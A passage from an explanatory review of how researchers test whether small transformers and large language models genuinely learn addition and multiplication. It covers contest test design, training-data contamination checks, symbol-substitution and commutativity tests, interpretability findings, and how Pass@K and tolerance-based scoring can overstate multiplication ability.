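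Ziming Liu designed a network with this gap in mind. *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition* proposes a layer that takes input only from the current column and the two to its right. Liu expected 99.5% accuracy and admitted to "somewhat hacking the 99% target". The 99.5% seems to be accuracy per digit rather than per sum. A digit goes wrong when the two columns to its right both add up to 9, which happens one time in 100, and a carry arrives from beyond them, which happens about half the time. The design would fail on carries through two or more columns, so it would get about 96.4% of whole sums exactly right, too low to qualify. The network that Liu trained had two such layers, so it could use input from five columns. A network limited to five columns could score up to 99.97% and still get every carry through four columns wrong. Whatever its score, Liu's network could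 not have entered AdderBoard, because it has no attention layer.

### What zero errors can prove

A model with an error rate of 3/n has at most a 5% chance of getting all n random sums right, by the inequality in the first section. So if a model makes no errors in n random sums, we can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 sums, that limit is 0.03%.

That limit applies only to sums drawn in the same way as the test sums. A model that fails on every sum with a carry through five or more columns is wrong on more than 2 × 10¹⁵ pairs, but its overall error rate is about one-thirteenth of the limit. A test that contains hardly any of these sums can't reveal the failure.

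The rule also assumes that nobody chose the model by its results on the same sums. AdderBoard's random sums all come from one published seed, 2025, so entrants can run the official test as often as they like before submitting. Suppose someone has twenty networks, each with an error rate of exactly 3/n. Each has a 5% chance of a perfect score, but if their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 64%. The April page lists "targeted fine-tuning" among the methods for three of the trained networks. This would undermine the test if the extra training used sums from seed 2025 that the network had got wrong, but not if it used fresh sums.

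Testing on fresh seeds is an easy remedy. Ganesan reported perfect scores on three seeds with the official program, and on another seed hidden from the agent. A new seed could change the result for networks close to the 99% threshold. One trained 95-parameter network scored 99.03%. If that is its true accuracy, it would score below 99% on more than a third of fresh tests.

### Ten edge cases among 10,010

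The ten edge cases partly make up for the lack of long carries, but they barely affect who qualifies. AdderBoard's written threshold refers only to the random sums, though its checking program prints a single combined count, such as 10,010 out of 10,010, which suggests that an edge case counts the same as any other sum. Paradigm's contest explicitly combines edge cases with random sums and sets the threshold at 99% of the total. A network could fail all ten edge cases there and still qualify, and the same appears to be true of AdderBoard.

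The edge cases matter more for the record holders, because a perfect score of 10,010 requires getting all of them right. Adding 1 to 9,999,999,999 sends a carry through nine columns, so a network that fails when a carry passes through five or more columns would get it wrong. But each of those nine columns is 9 + 0, so a network could get this sum right and still lose a carry in a long run of columns such as 4 + 5 or 7 + 2. The edge cases are also few and fixed, which makes them easy to include in training.

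A better test would use the same number of sums but choose them by carry length. *nanoGPT Arithmetic Explorer*, a program for training small transformers to add, already sorts held-out problems by their longest carry chain and reports accuracy for each length. In ten-digit sums with at least one carry, the longest run of 9s a carry passes through can span zero to nine columns. If a network made no errors on 1,000 random sums of each length, its error rate would be below about 0.3% at every length. The current test gives a tighter limit for typical sums but almost none for the hardest.

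### Small errors in different places

Long carries are an obvious weakness to test for, but trained networks can also fail on ordinary sums. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) trained transformers on a related task, deciding whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers was correct. They trained 150 networks at each of three lengths. Every network first had to pass two checks without error. Each check covered up to 20,000 pairs of numbers, and each pair was presented with the right answer and with every wrong answer that differed from it in one bit.

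On a much larger held-out test, one of the 150 networks made errors with 8-bit numbers, ten did with 10-bit numbers, and 44 did with 12-bit numbers. The errors were very rare. The ten faulty 10-bit networks made a median of five errors on about 3.1 million test examples. No two of these networks failed on the same example. To have a 95% chance of catching all ten with random examples, a tester would need to check 3,010,601, or about 96% of the whole set.

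Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also proved that choosing better examples can't avoid this problem in general. They described a circuit of two gates that recognises correct binary sums. Adding a third gate can make it accept any answer for one particular first number, while remaining correct for every other first number. With n-bit numbers there are 2ⁿ such faulty circuits, one for each first number, and each example exposes at most one of them. Ruling out all of them therefore takes at least 2ⁿ examples.

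The researchers constructed this worst case, and training may rarely produce anything like it. Most of their trained networks made no errors on the held-out test. The proof also applies only to testers who look at just inputs and outputs, and a tester can also examine how a very small network computes its answers. In Ganesan's five-parameter network, each answer digit depends almost entirely on the current column, the previous column and the previous answer digit. The two columns can hold 100 × 100 combinations of digits, and for each one the previous answer digit can take two values, depending on whether a carry had arrived, which makes 20,000 cases. A tester could prove the network correct on all 10²⁰ pairs by checking these cases and showing that the other digits have too little influence to change the answer. This would be harder for a trained network like MicroAdder, because nobody chose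 its weights for a stated purpose.

### Training MicroAdder on long carries

Long carries are rare in random sums, which is a problem for training as well as testing. In the final method, Zarechnev therefore chose 80% of the early training examples to contain many carries. For the 57-parameter network, which trained for 60,000 steps in about five minutes, this share fell steadily to zero between steps 15,000 and 45,000.

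An earlier version of the method used 30% and removed the extra carries whenever accuracy on single digits rose above 90%. According to Zarechnev, this rule stopped working with a larger share of carries, because the network never settled. Each time accuracy rose, the rule removed the extra carries, which lowered accuracy and brought the carries back. A fixed schedule avoided this cycle.

With the old method, about one in ten seeds produced a 75-parameter network that learned to add. With the new one, all three seeds succeeded at 74 parameters. Even if the old success rate was 40%, the top of the Wilson interval for one success in ten, three successes in a row would happen only about 6% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. But Zarechnev changed the share of carries and the schedule together, and the network was also slightly different, so we can't tell from this comparison how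 much the extra carries contributed.

Zarechnev's summary that the success rate rose to "100% of random seeds" overstates the result, since three successes out of three are compatible with a rate as low as 44%. The 100% figure also refers to the larger network. For the 57-parameter record, Zarechnev's code page, published under the name evindor, lists only one successful seed, 777. The contest requires only one working network, so entrants don't need to report how many runs failed.

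Adding long carries to the Neural GPU's training data helped it only with carries up to the lengths included. This limit doesn't matter in the contest, because a carry in a ten-digit sum can pass through at most nine columns, and training can include every length up to that. Zarechnev also reports that the 57-parameter network came to pass carries along through the digits it had already written, while the larger versions worked them out from the input digits. If so, it only has to look back a short way for each carry, however long the chain, and should be less likely to fail on long chains.

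### Eleven digits, and two

AdderBoard never tests numbers with more than ten digits, and many entries could not add them. *Addition Final*, which describes a hand-set network with 22 parameters, reports no errors on 100,000 held-out sums and states that longer numbers are intentionally unsupported. Ganesan's network has a position code that repeats every eleven places, the length of a ten-digit number plus the separator after it, so the matching columns of eleven-digit numbers would not line up. These networks are designed to add numbers of a fixed width, and adding longer ones would take the methods described in the previous section.

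Short numbers are also almost absent from the random test. A number drawn evenly from the whole range has ten digits 90% of the time, and the chance that both numbers in a pair are below 1,000 is one in 10¹⁴. A network could therefore get 2 + 2 wrong and still score 100% on the random sums, much as the Neural GPU failed on single digits padded with zeros. MicroAdder is unlikely to have this fault, because its training began with small numbers. A tester could check by trying all one million pairs of numbers below 1,000, which would take a little over two hours at the speed of MicroAdder's official test (10,010 sums in about 80 seconds).

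## Language models whose training data cannot be searched

Unlike the contestants in AdderBoard, someone who tests a large language model usually doesn't know how its training data was made. Companies train these models on much of the public web, and most don't publish the training text. An outsider therefore can't remove a sum from the text before training or check afterwards whether the text contained it.

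Even with a complete copy of the training text, a tester would have to decide what counts as an appearance of a sum, because a search for one form misses the others. The sum 48 + 76 might occur as "76+48=124", in words, as a row in a table of prices, or as the subtraction 124 − 48.

The risk that test sums appear in the training data depends heavily on the length of the numbers. Olmo 3 is a rare capable model whose developers publish its training data. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* found most of its two-digit test sums in the data from the later stages of Olmo 3's training, but only one of 98 four-digit sums and none of the six-digit ones. The search did not cover the much larger body of text from the first stage.

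### The overlap check of 2020

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes an early attempt to check whether arithmetic test problems appeared in a model's training data. The researchers gave the model 2,000 random additions and 2,000 random subtractions of numbers below 1,000. With worked examples in the prompt, the largest version got 80.2% of the additions and 94.2% of the subtractions right. The researchers then searched the training text for each problem, written with either a plus or minus sign and an equals sign, or the operation as a word. They found 17 of the additions (0.8%) and two of the subtractions (0.1%).

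GPT-3 got about 1,604 three-digit additions right, so even if it had stored all 17 that the search found in its training data, nearly 1,590 correct answers would need another explanation. The search looked for the two numbers only in the order used in the test question, but including the reverse order would probably only double the share of matches. Even if ten other ways of writing a sum were each as common as the two searched forms combined, matches in all ten would cover less than a tenth of the test. The search is good evidence that GPT-3 had not stored most three-digit sums as whole problems.

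It provides much less evidence about two-digit sums, on which GPT-3 scored 100%, because the Olmo search suggests that most of them appear somewhere in a large training text.

The researchers also found that GPT-3's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, as in answering 415 instead of 425 for 268 + 157. They took this as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation. Nothing about a plain table of sums would cause this particular error. But a model that estimates an answer from similar sums can also be off by exactly ten, like the image networks of Liu and colleagues that gave 121 for 66 + 65. Missed carries are therefore evidence against a table of whole sums but not for column addition.

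### Frequent and rare numbers

Even if a model has not stored a sum, its answer may depend on how often the numbers in that sum appeared in training. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested this on GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, because its training text was public. They counted how often each number occurred in that text, and how often numbers occurred within five words of each other. Then they asked GPT-J to add and multiply pairs of numbers, the first below 100 and the second from 1 to 50.

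The measure is accuracy on the most frequent tenth of the items minus accuracy on the least frequent tenth. A model that has learned to add should show almost no gap. The table gives the results for prompts that contain two worked examples.

| Operation | Overall accuracy | Gap by frequency of the first number | Gap by frequency of both numbers together | Gap by frequency of the first number with the answer |
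|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 points | 21.7 points | 21.9 points |
| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 points | 79.3 points | 89.9 points |

Even the rarer numbers in this test occurred millions of times in the training text, so GPT-J had plenty of opportunity to learn what they meant. Razeghi and colleagues criticise the GPT-3 check because it looked only for whole problems, whereas they found that the frequency of a single number predicts accuracy.

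The gap does not show that GPT-J was recalling answers, and Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Common numbers may be easier to calculate with. Round numbers such as 10, 20 and 50, for example, occur often in text and are easy to add and multiply. That can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy on products of 23 and of 24 differed by more than 20 points and neither number is round. Frequency could also affect how precisely the model represents a number, without the model storing any answers. A fairer comparison would match frequent and rare numbers by difficulty, for instance by the number of carries.

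Equal accuracy on rare and frequent numbers would be weak evidence that a model has learned arithmetic, because a model that had stored every sum in the test would also score equally well on both. Razeghi and colleagues therefore treat a gap of zero between the two accuracies as possibly necessary for a claim of reasoning, but probably not sufficient. Nobody can measure this gap for a model whose training text is secret.

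### Sums too long to have been stored

A tester who can't search the training text can instead draw long sums at random. A model is as unlikely to have stored these as it is to have stored AdderBoard's ten-digit sums. Even if the training text contained a trillion different sums of two 20-digit numbers, the chance that a random test sum of that length was among them would be about one in 8 × 10²⁷.

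Bie and colleagues drew their test sums in this way, with 100 for each length up to 100 digits. The next section deals with scores by number of digits, but the kinds of mistake are relevant here. Two kinds were especially common:

- In a misalignment, the model adds one number as if it were shifted sideways. For 555,555 + 123,456 this could give 5,679,006 instead of 679,011.
- In a close carry error, the model carries from a column whose total is 9, or fails to carry from one whose total is 10. An example is answering 39 for 10 + 19.

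Together they account for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. They look like slips in a column-by-column calculation. The close carry errors also partly fit the shortcut of looking only one column ahead, described in the first section.

Bie and colleagues then took sums with exactly 15 close carries and recorded how many of those carries the model got right before its first carry error. Several models' results were close to what we would expect if each close carry failed independently with the same probability p. The chance of a fully correct answer is then (1 − p)¹⁵, or 74% if p is 2%. Such a model is clearly not recalling answers. It is following something like the right procedure, but one step sometimes fails. Whether it has learned addition depends on how reliable we require it to be.

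### When a program does the adding

One version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same study could run code, and it did much better than the others. It usually wrote a short Python script and copied out the result. Its remaining errors came from sums where it didn't run code or copied the answer wrongly.

A test that lets a model run Python measures whether the system can turn a question into a correct program and report the output. Most users need that ability, and it is sensible to build a product this way. But Python does the adding, so the score is almost no evidence of whether the model's trained weights can add. AdderBoard addresses the same problem by forbidding addition in the code around the model. To test the model itself, a tester has to switch the tools off or check the log of each run for tool use. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, says that reliance on external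 tools increasingly overshadows research on what models can calculate by themselves.

A model that writes out its working still produces every digit itself. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the final version of Olmo 3 was 6.2 percentage points more accurate when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, on the problems where it finished both kinds of answer. Testers should report whether they allowed written working, since a model may add reliably with it and unreliably without it.

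### Ten new symbols

Another substitute for held-out sums is to write the same arithmetic in a different notation. In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced the ten digits with ten letters, reasoning that a model that has learned the rule should be able to apply it to any symbols. In their example, u stands for 0, d for 1, a for 2 and so on up to c for 9, so 1996 + 126 = 2122 becomes dcce + dae = adaa.

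The study's dataset contains 100,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to about 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. A subset of these was rewritten in symbols, using ten different assignments of letters to digits. The prompt included every sum of two single symbols, instructions for adding column by column, and two worked examples. In the main comparison, 12 leading models got between 73.8% and 99.8% of ordinary sums exactly right. The table shows some of the results.

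| Model | Ordinary digits | New symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.81% | 7.51% |
| GPT-4o | 93.39% | 9.59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.92% | 16.14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.88% | 14.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with extended reasoning | 99.16% | 55.99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.63% | 4.01% |
| Llama 70B, retrained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 | 74.19% | 27.19% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that current language models add by matching patterns and have not learned the rule. Their abstract gives the accuracy with symbols as 7.5% or less, which is misleading as a summary because 7.5% is the score of one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The full results range from zero for a small, older model to 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

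New symbols test reading and translation as well as addition. The model has to tell the letters apart, even though it may receive several of them as a single token. It then has to either add each column using an unfamiliar table or translate the letters into digits and the answer back into letters. The same problem arose with Zeng and colleagues' models, whose training questions contained no zeros.

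Exact-match scoring on long numbers also magnifies small weaknesses. Suppose a sum has 19 columns and the model's errors in different columns are independent. A score of 7.5% then means that the model gets 87% of columns right, and a score of 56% means that it gets 97% right. The fall from ordinary digits is still large, since the score of 99.81% there means 99.99% of columns are right. But a model that gets 87% of columns right in a new notation has not lost the procedure altogether.

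The prompt with symbols also included a table and instructions, while the prompt for ordinary sums only asked the model to think step by step. When Yan and colleagues added rules and worked examples to ordinary sums, most of the models they tried got worse. They reported a 29.49% drop for Qwen2.5-7B. Part of the drop with symbols may therefore come from the longer prompt. Testing ordinary digits with the same table and instructions would have separated the two effects.

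In a further experiment, Qwen2.5-7B added numbers of up to three digits. It got 85% of the sums right with ordinary digits and 55% with letters in their place, but only 1.3% when each digit stood for a different digit. The symbols in the last version were familiar, which suggests that the model had trouble ignoring their usual meaning.

These points weaken the conclusion that the models had no rule, but the results still count against the models, because the prompt contained everything needed to work out the answer and most of them could not do so reliably. A tester could measure the reading problem by asking a model to translate the symbols into digits without doing the addition. If it translates nearly every number correctly but still fails to add, misreading the symbols doesn't explain the failure.

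The result may also be out of date. In the table, the two models trained to reason at length did far better than comparable ones, so the models of late 2026 might do better again, but nobody seems to have published the same test on them. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 combinations of task and number format, including numbers of unfamiliar length, but none of its tasks was adding with new symbols.

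Changing the base is a milder version of the same idea. In base 7, the columns stand for ones, sevens and forty-nines, so 26 + 35 is 64, while a model that falls back on decimal addition will answer 61. The digits keep their values and only the carrying changes, which removes much of the reading problem. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) compares base 7 with base 10 and points out that the same number of digits covers different ranges. Four digits reach 9,999 in base 10 but only the equivalent of 2,400 in base 7, so problems matched by digit count use smaller quantities in base 7.

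### Swapping the two numbers

Addition gives the same result in either order, so a model that gets a + b right and b + a wrong has not computed addition on that pair. Yan and colleagues tested models on 50,000 pairs, each made up of both orders of a sum, and counted the pairs that a model got right in only one order. They report failures on up to 20% of pairs in their abstract, but the highest count in their results is 13,324, or 26.6%, for Llama 3.1 8B.

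Many of the failures in that figure could come from unreliability alone, which the model's accuracy already shows. Llama 3.1 8B got only 43% of ordinary sums right. If it had an independent 43% chance of getting each order of a sum right, it would get exactly one order right in 2 × 0.43 × 0.57, or 49%, of pairs.

The repeated attempts are better evidence. For some models, Yan and colleagues asked each question ten times with some randomness in the choice of words, and counted the pairs that a model got right all ten times in one order and wrong all ten times in the other. If the chance of a right answer were p in both orders, the probability of this would be 2p¹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰, which is never more than about one in 524,000. Among 50,000 pairs, one would expect fewer than 0.1 such cases, but Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771. Chance can't explain that many, so the order of the numbers clearly affected the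 model's answers, which means it was computing some function other than addition.

Passing the check proves little, because many wrong rules also give the same answer when the two numbers are swapped. Multiplication passes, as does a program that always answers 9, or a lookup table that can swap the two numbers. Two checks are stronger together: a + 0 must equal a, and adding one to b must add one to the answer, so a model that answers 125 for 57 + 68 must answer 126 for 57 + 69. Any function that satisfies both for all whole numbers is addition, but a tester can only try a sample. Since a computer can easily calculate the right answers to sums, consistency checks in arithmetic are mainly useful for showing what kind of mistake a model makes.

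### Evidence from inside the models

When testers can't know what a model has stored, they can still look for the method it uses if its weights are public. Nikankin and colleagues, who found the "bag of heuristics" mentioned in the first section, studied four such models and traced the rules to individual neurons, the units of the network. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that interval. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to particular remainders, and their combined effect is to give the right answer, 158, the highest score.

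The researchers tested this account by switching neurons off. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. Switching off the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the sums to which it applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other sums fell by less. In Pythia, a model whose developers saved copies during training, the rules developed gradually, with no sign that they replaced an earlier method, whereas the small network first memorised a modular table and then switched to rotation.

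In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. They found that the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving around a circle of twelve months. It uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the adding step with small examples. The model places each number on several circles, much as the modular adders did, and each circle records the remainder after division by a different number. On the circles for 2, 5 and 10, the number 17 sits at 1, 2 and 7. To add 6 and 8, the model adds their positions on each circle separately and gets 0, 4 and 4, which are the positions of 14.

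Feucht and colleagues traced this step to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. Switching them off cut accuracy on sums of numbers from 1 to 100 from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer cut it only to 86%. They also copied the internal state for 6 + 8 into a question about months, and the model tended to answer February. Copying in the other direction recovered the sum from many questions about months, even ones the model had got wrong. When asked which month is twenty months after October, for example, it had computed 30 but failed to convert this to the right month.

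This is strong evidence against a table of memorised sums, at least for small numbers. A neuron that responds to 6 also responds to 16, and the same neurons work on questions that contain no plus sign. Searching the training text could not have shown this. These findings may also fit the bag of heuristics, since a neuron that tracks a remainder is one kind of rule that Nikankin and colleagues describe. The two studies looked at closely related models and may partly describe the same neurons in different terms.

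But the module by itself only computes addition modulo 100. Its circles correspond to division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, all of which divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Some other part of the model has to supply the hundreds. The experiments fit this, since copying a state that encoded 14 into an ordinary sum made the model more likely to answer 114 as well. Feucht and colleagues think they may have missed neurons for larger circles. They also had to make the signals ten times stronger than normal to steer the model's answers, and Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" for a similar reason.

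Having the module does not guarantee right answers either. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), the same model answered every question about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 36.3% of them when sums could go up to 96.

Evidence from inside the model also bears on the objection that changing the notation tests reading rather than arithmetic. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama models use a common core of neurons for arithmetic problems written in symbols, in words and in Python. When a model got a problem right in one format and wrong in another, copying the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions. This fits the view that the formats share the same arithmetic and that the errors arise before it.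 However, neurons this late in the model may already hold the answer, in which case copying their activity only transfers that answer. All three formats also used ordinary numerals, so the result may not extend to invented symbols.

All of this concerns numbers that fit into one token, which in these Llama models means numbers below 1,000. Longer sums need carries between tokens, and there is less evidence about these. Researchers can sometimes trace every carry in small networks trained only to add, as Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) did in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*. Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied Mistral-7B, a general language model, in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* They found a few attention components that each control carries of a different length. They raised the model's accuracy on 20-digit sums from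 2% to 38% by intervening in it as it ran.

In the Olmo study, a simple classifier could read the carries from the model's internal activity, both before and after the last stage of training. The researcher then tried to change a carry from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, and checked whether only the expected digit of the answer changed. On 64 test pairs, the more successful of two methods produced the predicted answer at most 12.5% of the time, and the other never did. The model may spread each carry over many places, or the interventions may have missed the right place. Until someone can change a carry and get the predicted sum, a classifier's ability to read it doesn't establish that the model uses it to add.

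## Repeated attempts and near misses in language models' multiplication

Adding two n-digit numbers takes one short step per column. Multiplying them by the school method takes n² single-digit products, which then have to be added up, so language models start to fail at multiplication on much shorter numbers than at addition. Their multiplication scores often fall somewhere between zero and perfect. In that range, a scoring rule that counts the best of many attempts, or gives credit for nearly right answers, can make a model that multiplies poorly look good at it.

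### One right answer in 32 attempts

A language model may answer the same question differently each time. Pass@K is the share of problems for which at least one of K attempts is right. The calculation is the same as for the best of several training runs. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, all K fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so

Pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

A model that is right 10% of the time has a 96.6% chance (1 − 0.9³²) of giving at least one correct answer in 32 independent attempts. A program that picks a digit at random does equally well when the question asks only for the last digit of a product.

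*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (October 2026) measured the effect in eight reasoning models, which added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in base 7 and base 10. Each model had 32 attempts at each of 50 problems for every combination of base, operation and length. The table shows four of the base-7 results. The last column applies the formula to the first-attempt accuracy.

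| Model | Task in base 7 | First attempt | Pass@32 | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Addition, 3 digits | 8% | 98% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | Multiplication, 6 digits | 14% | 84% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | Multiplication, 4 digits | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B | Multiplication, 7 or more digits | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The formula overestimates Pass@K for the 14B model because it assumes that all problems are equally hard. A model that always solved the same 14% of problems and never solved the rest would still have a Pass@32 of 14%. Variation in difficulty can only lower Pass@K below the formula's value for the average p, so the two results above the formula must come from chance. Four right answers out of 50 first attempts are compatible with a true rate of 3% to 19%, and none out of 50 with a rate of up to 7%.

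All eight models solved every base-10 addition problem within 32 attempts. A model that was right only one time in five would have a 96% chance of doing the same on 50 problems. The models are probably much more accurate than that on ten-digit sums, but their perfect Pass@32 doesn't show it.

Pass@32 shows what a model can sometimes do. The product of two six-digit numbers in base 7 has 11 or 12 digits, too many to guess, so the 14B model must have been able to carry out a long multiplication at least occasionally. Failures are harder to interpret because some of the models may have run out of tokens before they finished. Each attempt could use at most 10,240 tokens, and in at least one condition the average attempt reached that limit.

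### Choosing an answer without the key

Someone who uses a model to multiply and gets 32 answers has no way of knowing which one is right. Pass@K relies on an answer key to identify the correct answer. A majority vote, also called self-consistency, takes the most common answer, so it doesn't require a key.

Voting works better when a model's wrong answers differ from one another. If the model that is right 10% of the time never makes the same mistake twice, the right answer wins whenever it occurs at least twice in 32 attempts, which happens 84% of the time. If it always makes the same mistake, the right answer needs at least 17 votes, which has a probability of about one in a billion. Pass@32 is 96.6% in both cases.

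The October study compared voting with an answer key on pairs of mathematics problems, but it did not report votes for arithmetic. The final scores differed by at most 1.6 percentage points. Those scores counted only the second problem of each pair, which did not depend on the answer to the first, so they don't measure how often the vote was right.

Checking remainders after division by 9 can catch some wrong products. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9, and the remainders of two factors determine the remainder of their product. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (Kasliwal, 2026), a small transformer answered 43,992 for 983 × 43. The factors leave remainders of 2 and 7, whose product is 14, so the right answer must leave 5, as the true product, 42,269, does. The transformer's answer leaves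 0, so it must be wrong. About one in nine random wrong answers would also pass, so the check works best together with a vote among repeated attempts.

### Fifty problems

If a model answers 45 of 50 problems correctly, the 95% Wilson interval for its true accuracy is about 79% to 96%. More attempts per problem do not narrow this interval much if the problems differ in difficulty. The 32 attempts per problem produced 1,600 answers in each condition, but a Pass@32 of 84% still means the model solved 42 of 50 problems at least once, which gives an interval of 72% to 92%.

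The extra attempts are more useful for estimating a model's reliability. A tester can average accuracy over all 32 attempts instead of reporting only the first, or count the problems the model gets right every time. Pass@K is lenient because it requires only one correct attempt, but this last measure is very strict. A model that is right 90% of the time, independently on each attempt, gets all 32 right on only 3.4% of problems.

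Small tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Kasliwal's network got none of 25 multiplication problems right in a first test and 112 of 1,000 in a second. A network with 11.2% accuracy would miss all 25 problems about 5% of the time, so the first score could be due to chance, but the problems in that test may also have been harder.

### Products that are nearly right

If a model gets each digit of an eight-digit product right 95% of the time, independently, it gets the whole product right only about 66% of the time (0.95⁸).

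Digit errors are rarely independent, so a per-digit score does not determine the exact-match score. If a model gets 95% of digits right, an eight-digit product contains 0.4 wrong digits on average. The exact-match score would be 60% if no product had more than one wrong digit, and 95% if every wrong product had all eight digits wrong.

According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, language models have particular trouble with the middle digits of a product, and more trouble with the last digit than the first. A rough estimate usually gives the first digit, and the last depends only on the last digits of the two factors. A program that got these two right and guessed the other six digits of an eight-digit product at random would get 32.5% of the digits right on average, but only one product in a million exactly right.

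In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) examined the errors language models make when multiplying. They gave 16,991 multiplication problems, with factors of one to four digits, to five small base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. The models always output the most likely next token, so repeated attempts would have given the same answers.

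One of the models, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% of the products exactly right, and its wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. Such small errors are weak evidence that the model can multiply, since a program that got the first two digits right and guessed the rest would also be off by roughly 1%. As with the tolerance of ±1 for handwritten sums, close answers show only that the model can estimate.

Of the 3,542 wrong digits that Qwen3.5-2B wrote in the tens column, 92.7% matched the right digit in being odd or even. Random guessing would give 44.4%, since four of the nine possible wrong digits match in this way. In the two highest columns, which only the largest products reach, most wrong digits were off by exactly one.

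Such a figure needs a baseline. In the units column, a similar share of wrong digits (89.8%) had the right parity, but chance alone would give 79.1%, because three quarters of all products are even and the model wrote mostly even digits in that column.

Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model tracks the parity of the tens digit more reliably than the digit itself. The product's remainder after division by 20 would be enough to produce the pattern, because it fixes both the last digit and the parity of the tens digit. A model that computed this remainder correctly but only roughly estimated the product's size might answer 1,672 for 47 × 36 instead of 1,692. The researchers did not look inside the models to test any explanation. The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68% to 70%, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B.

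The pattern is evidence against random guessing, but it doesn't show that the model can multiply. It could also make a majority vote over sampled answers less reliable, because two wrong attempts are more likely to agree if most wrong tens digits come from four possibilities instead of nine.

A model's written working can show more about a near miss than the digits of its answer. In Kasliwal's example, the network split 983 × 43 into six smaller products, from 900 × 40 to 3 × 3, and got all six right, but then added them up wrongly in a single step. Exact match rightly counts the answer as wrong, but it doesn't show that the error was in the addition. Kasliwal proposes adding the terms two at a time, but did not test this.

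### How accuracy falls with length

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, gave language models the same multiplication problems as text, images and, where possible, audio. They measured difficulty by multiplying the total number of digits in the two factors by the number of digits that are not zero. The difficulty of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16, and the difficulty of multiplying two five-digit numbers without zeros is 10 × 10 = 100. They fitted a curve to each model's results. The table gives the accuracy those curves predict for typed numbers without zeros.

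| Model | 2 × 2 digits | 3 × 3 digits | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 92% | 18% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | almost 100% | 99.5% | 68% | 0.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | almost 100% | 98% | 67% | 3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | almost 100% | 97% | 72% | 8% |

The curves are only approximate, but accuracy falls very steeply. Either each step becomes much less reliable as the numbers grow, or the models stop calculating step by step. Misreading does not explain the fall, since the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time in separate checks. Independent errors at a constant rate per step, which roughly fitted several models' carries in addition, do not explain it either. A three-digit multiplication takes nine single-digit products and a five-digit one takes 25. If GPT-5.4 gets 99.5% of three-digit problems right, such errors would leave it with about 98.6% of five-digit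 problems right, not 0.6%.

Small models that answer immediately start to fail at shorter numbers. In tests by Bolton and colleagues, Gemma 4 E2B correctly multiplied 40% of pairs of two-digit numbers, 2.6% of pairs of three-digit numbers, and 0.8% of pairs with one three-digit and one four-digit number. Qwen3.5-2B did better on pairs of three-digit numbers, getting 26.5% right.

A lenient scoring rule can hide how much accuracy falls as numbers get longer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) accepts any answer within 0.5% of the right one. For 20,000,000 × 50,000,000, that includes every number within five trillion of the true product. Under this rule, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 100% on eight-digit numbers, although the table above shows that the larger GPT-4o's exact accuracy is close to zero on five-digit numbers. Patil and colleagues asked for step-by-step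 solutions, which may explain part of the difference. All seven of their models scored zero on 15-digit numbers, so the answers were not even within 0.5%, or the models never finished.

The number of problems behind these scores is also uncertain. Patil and colleagues report using 50 per level, but some of their scores for other tasks, such as 17% and 67%, are impossible with 50 problems.

### Written reasoning and the newest models

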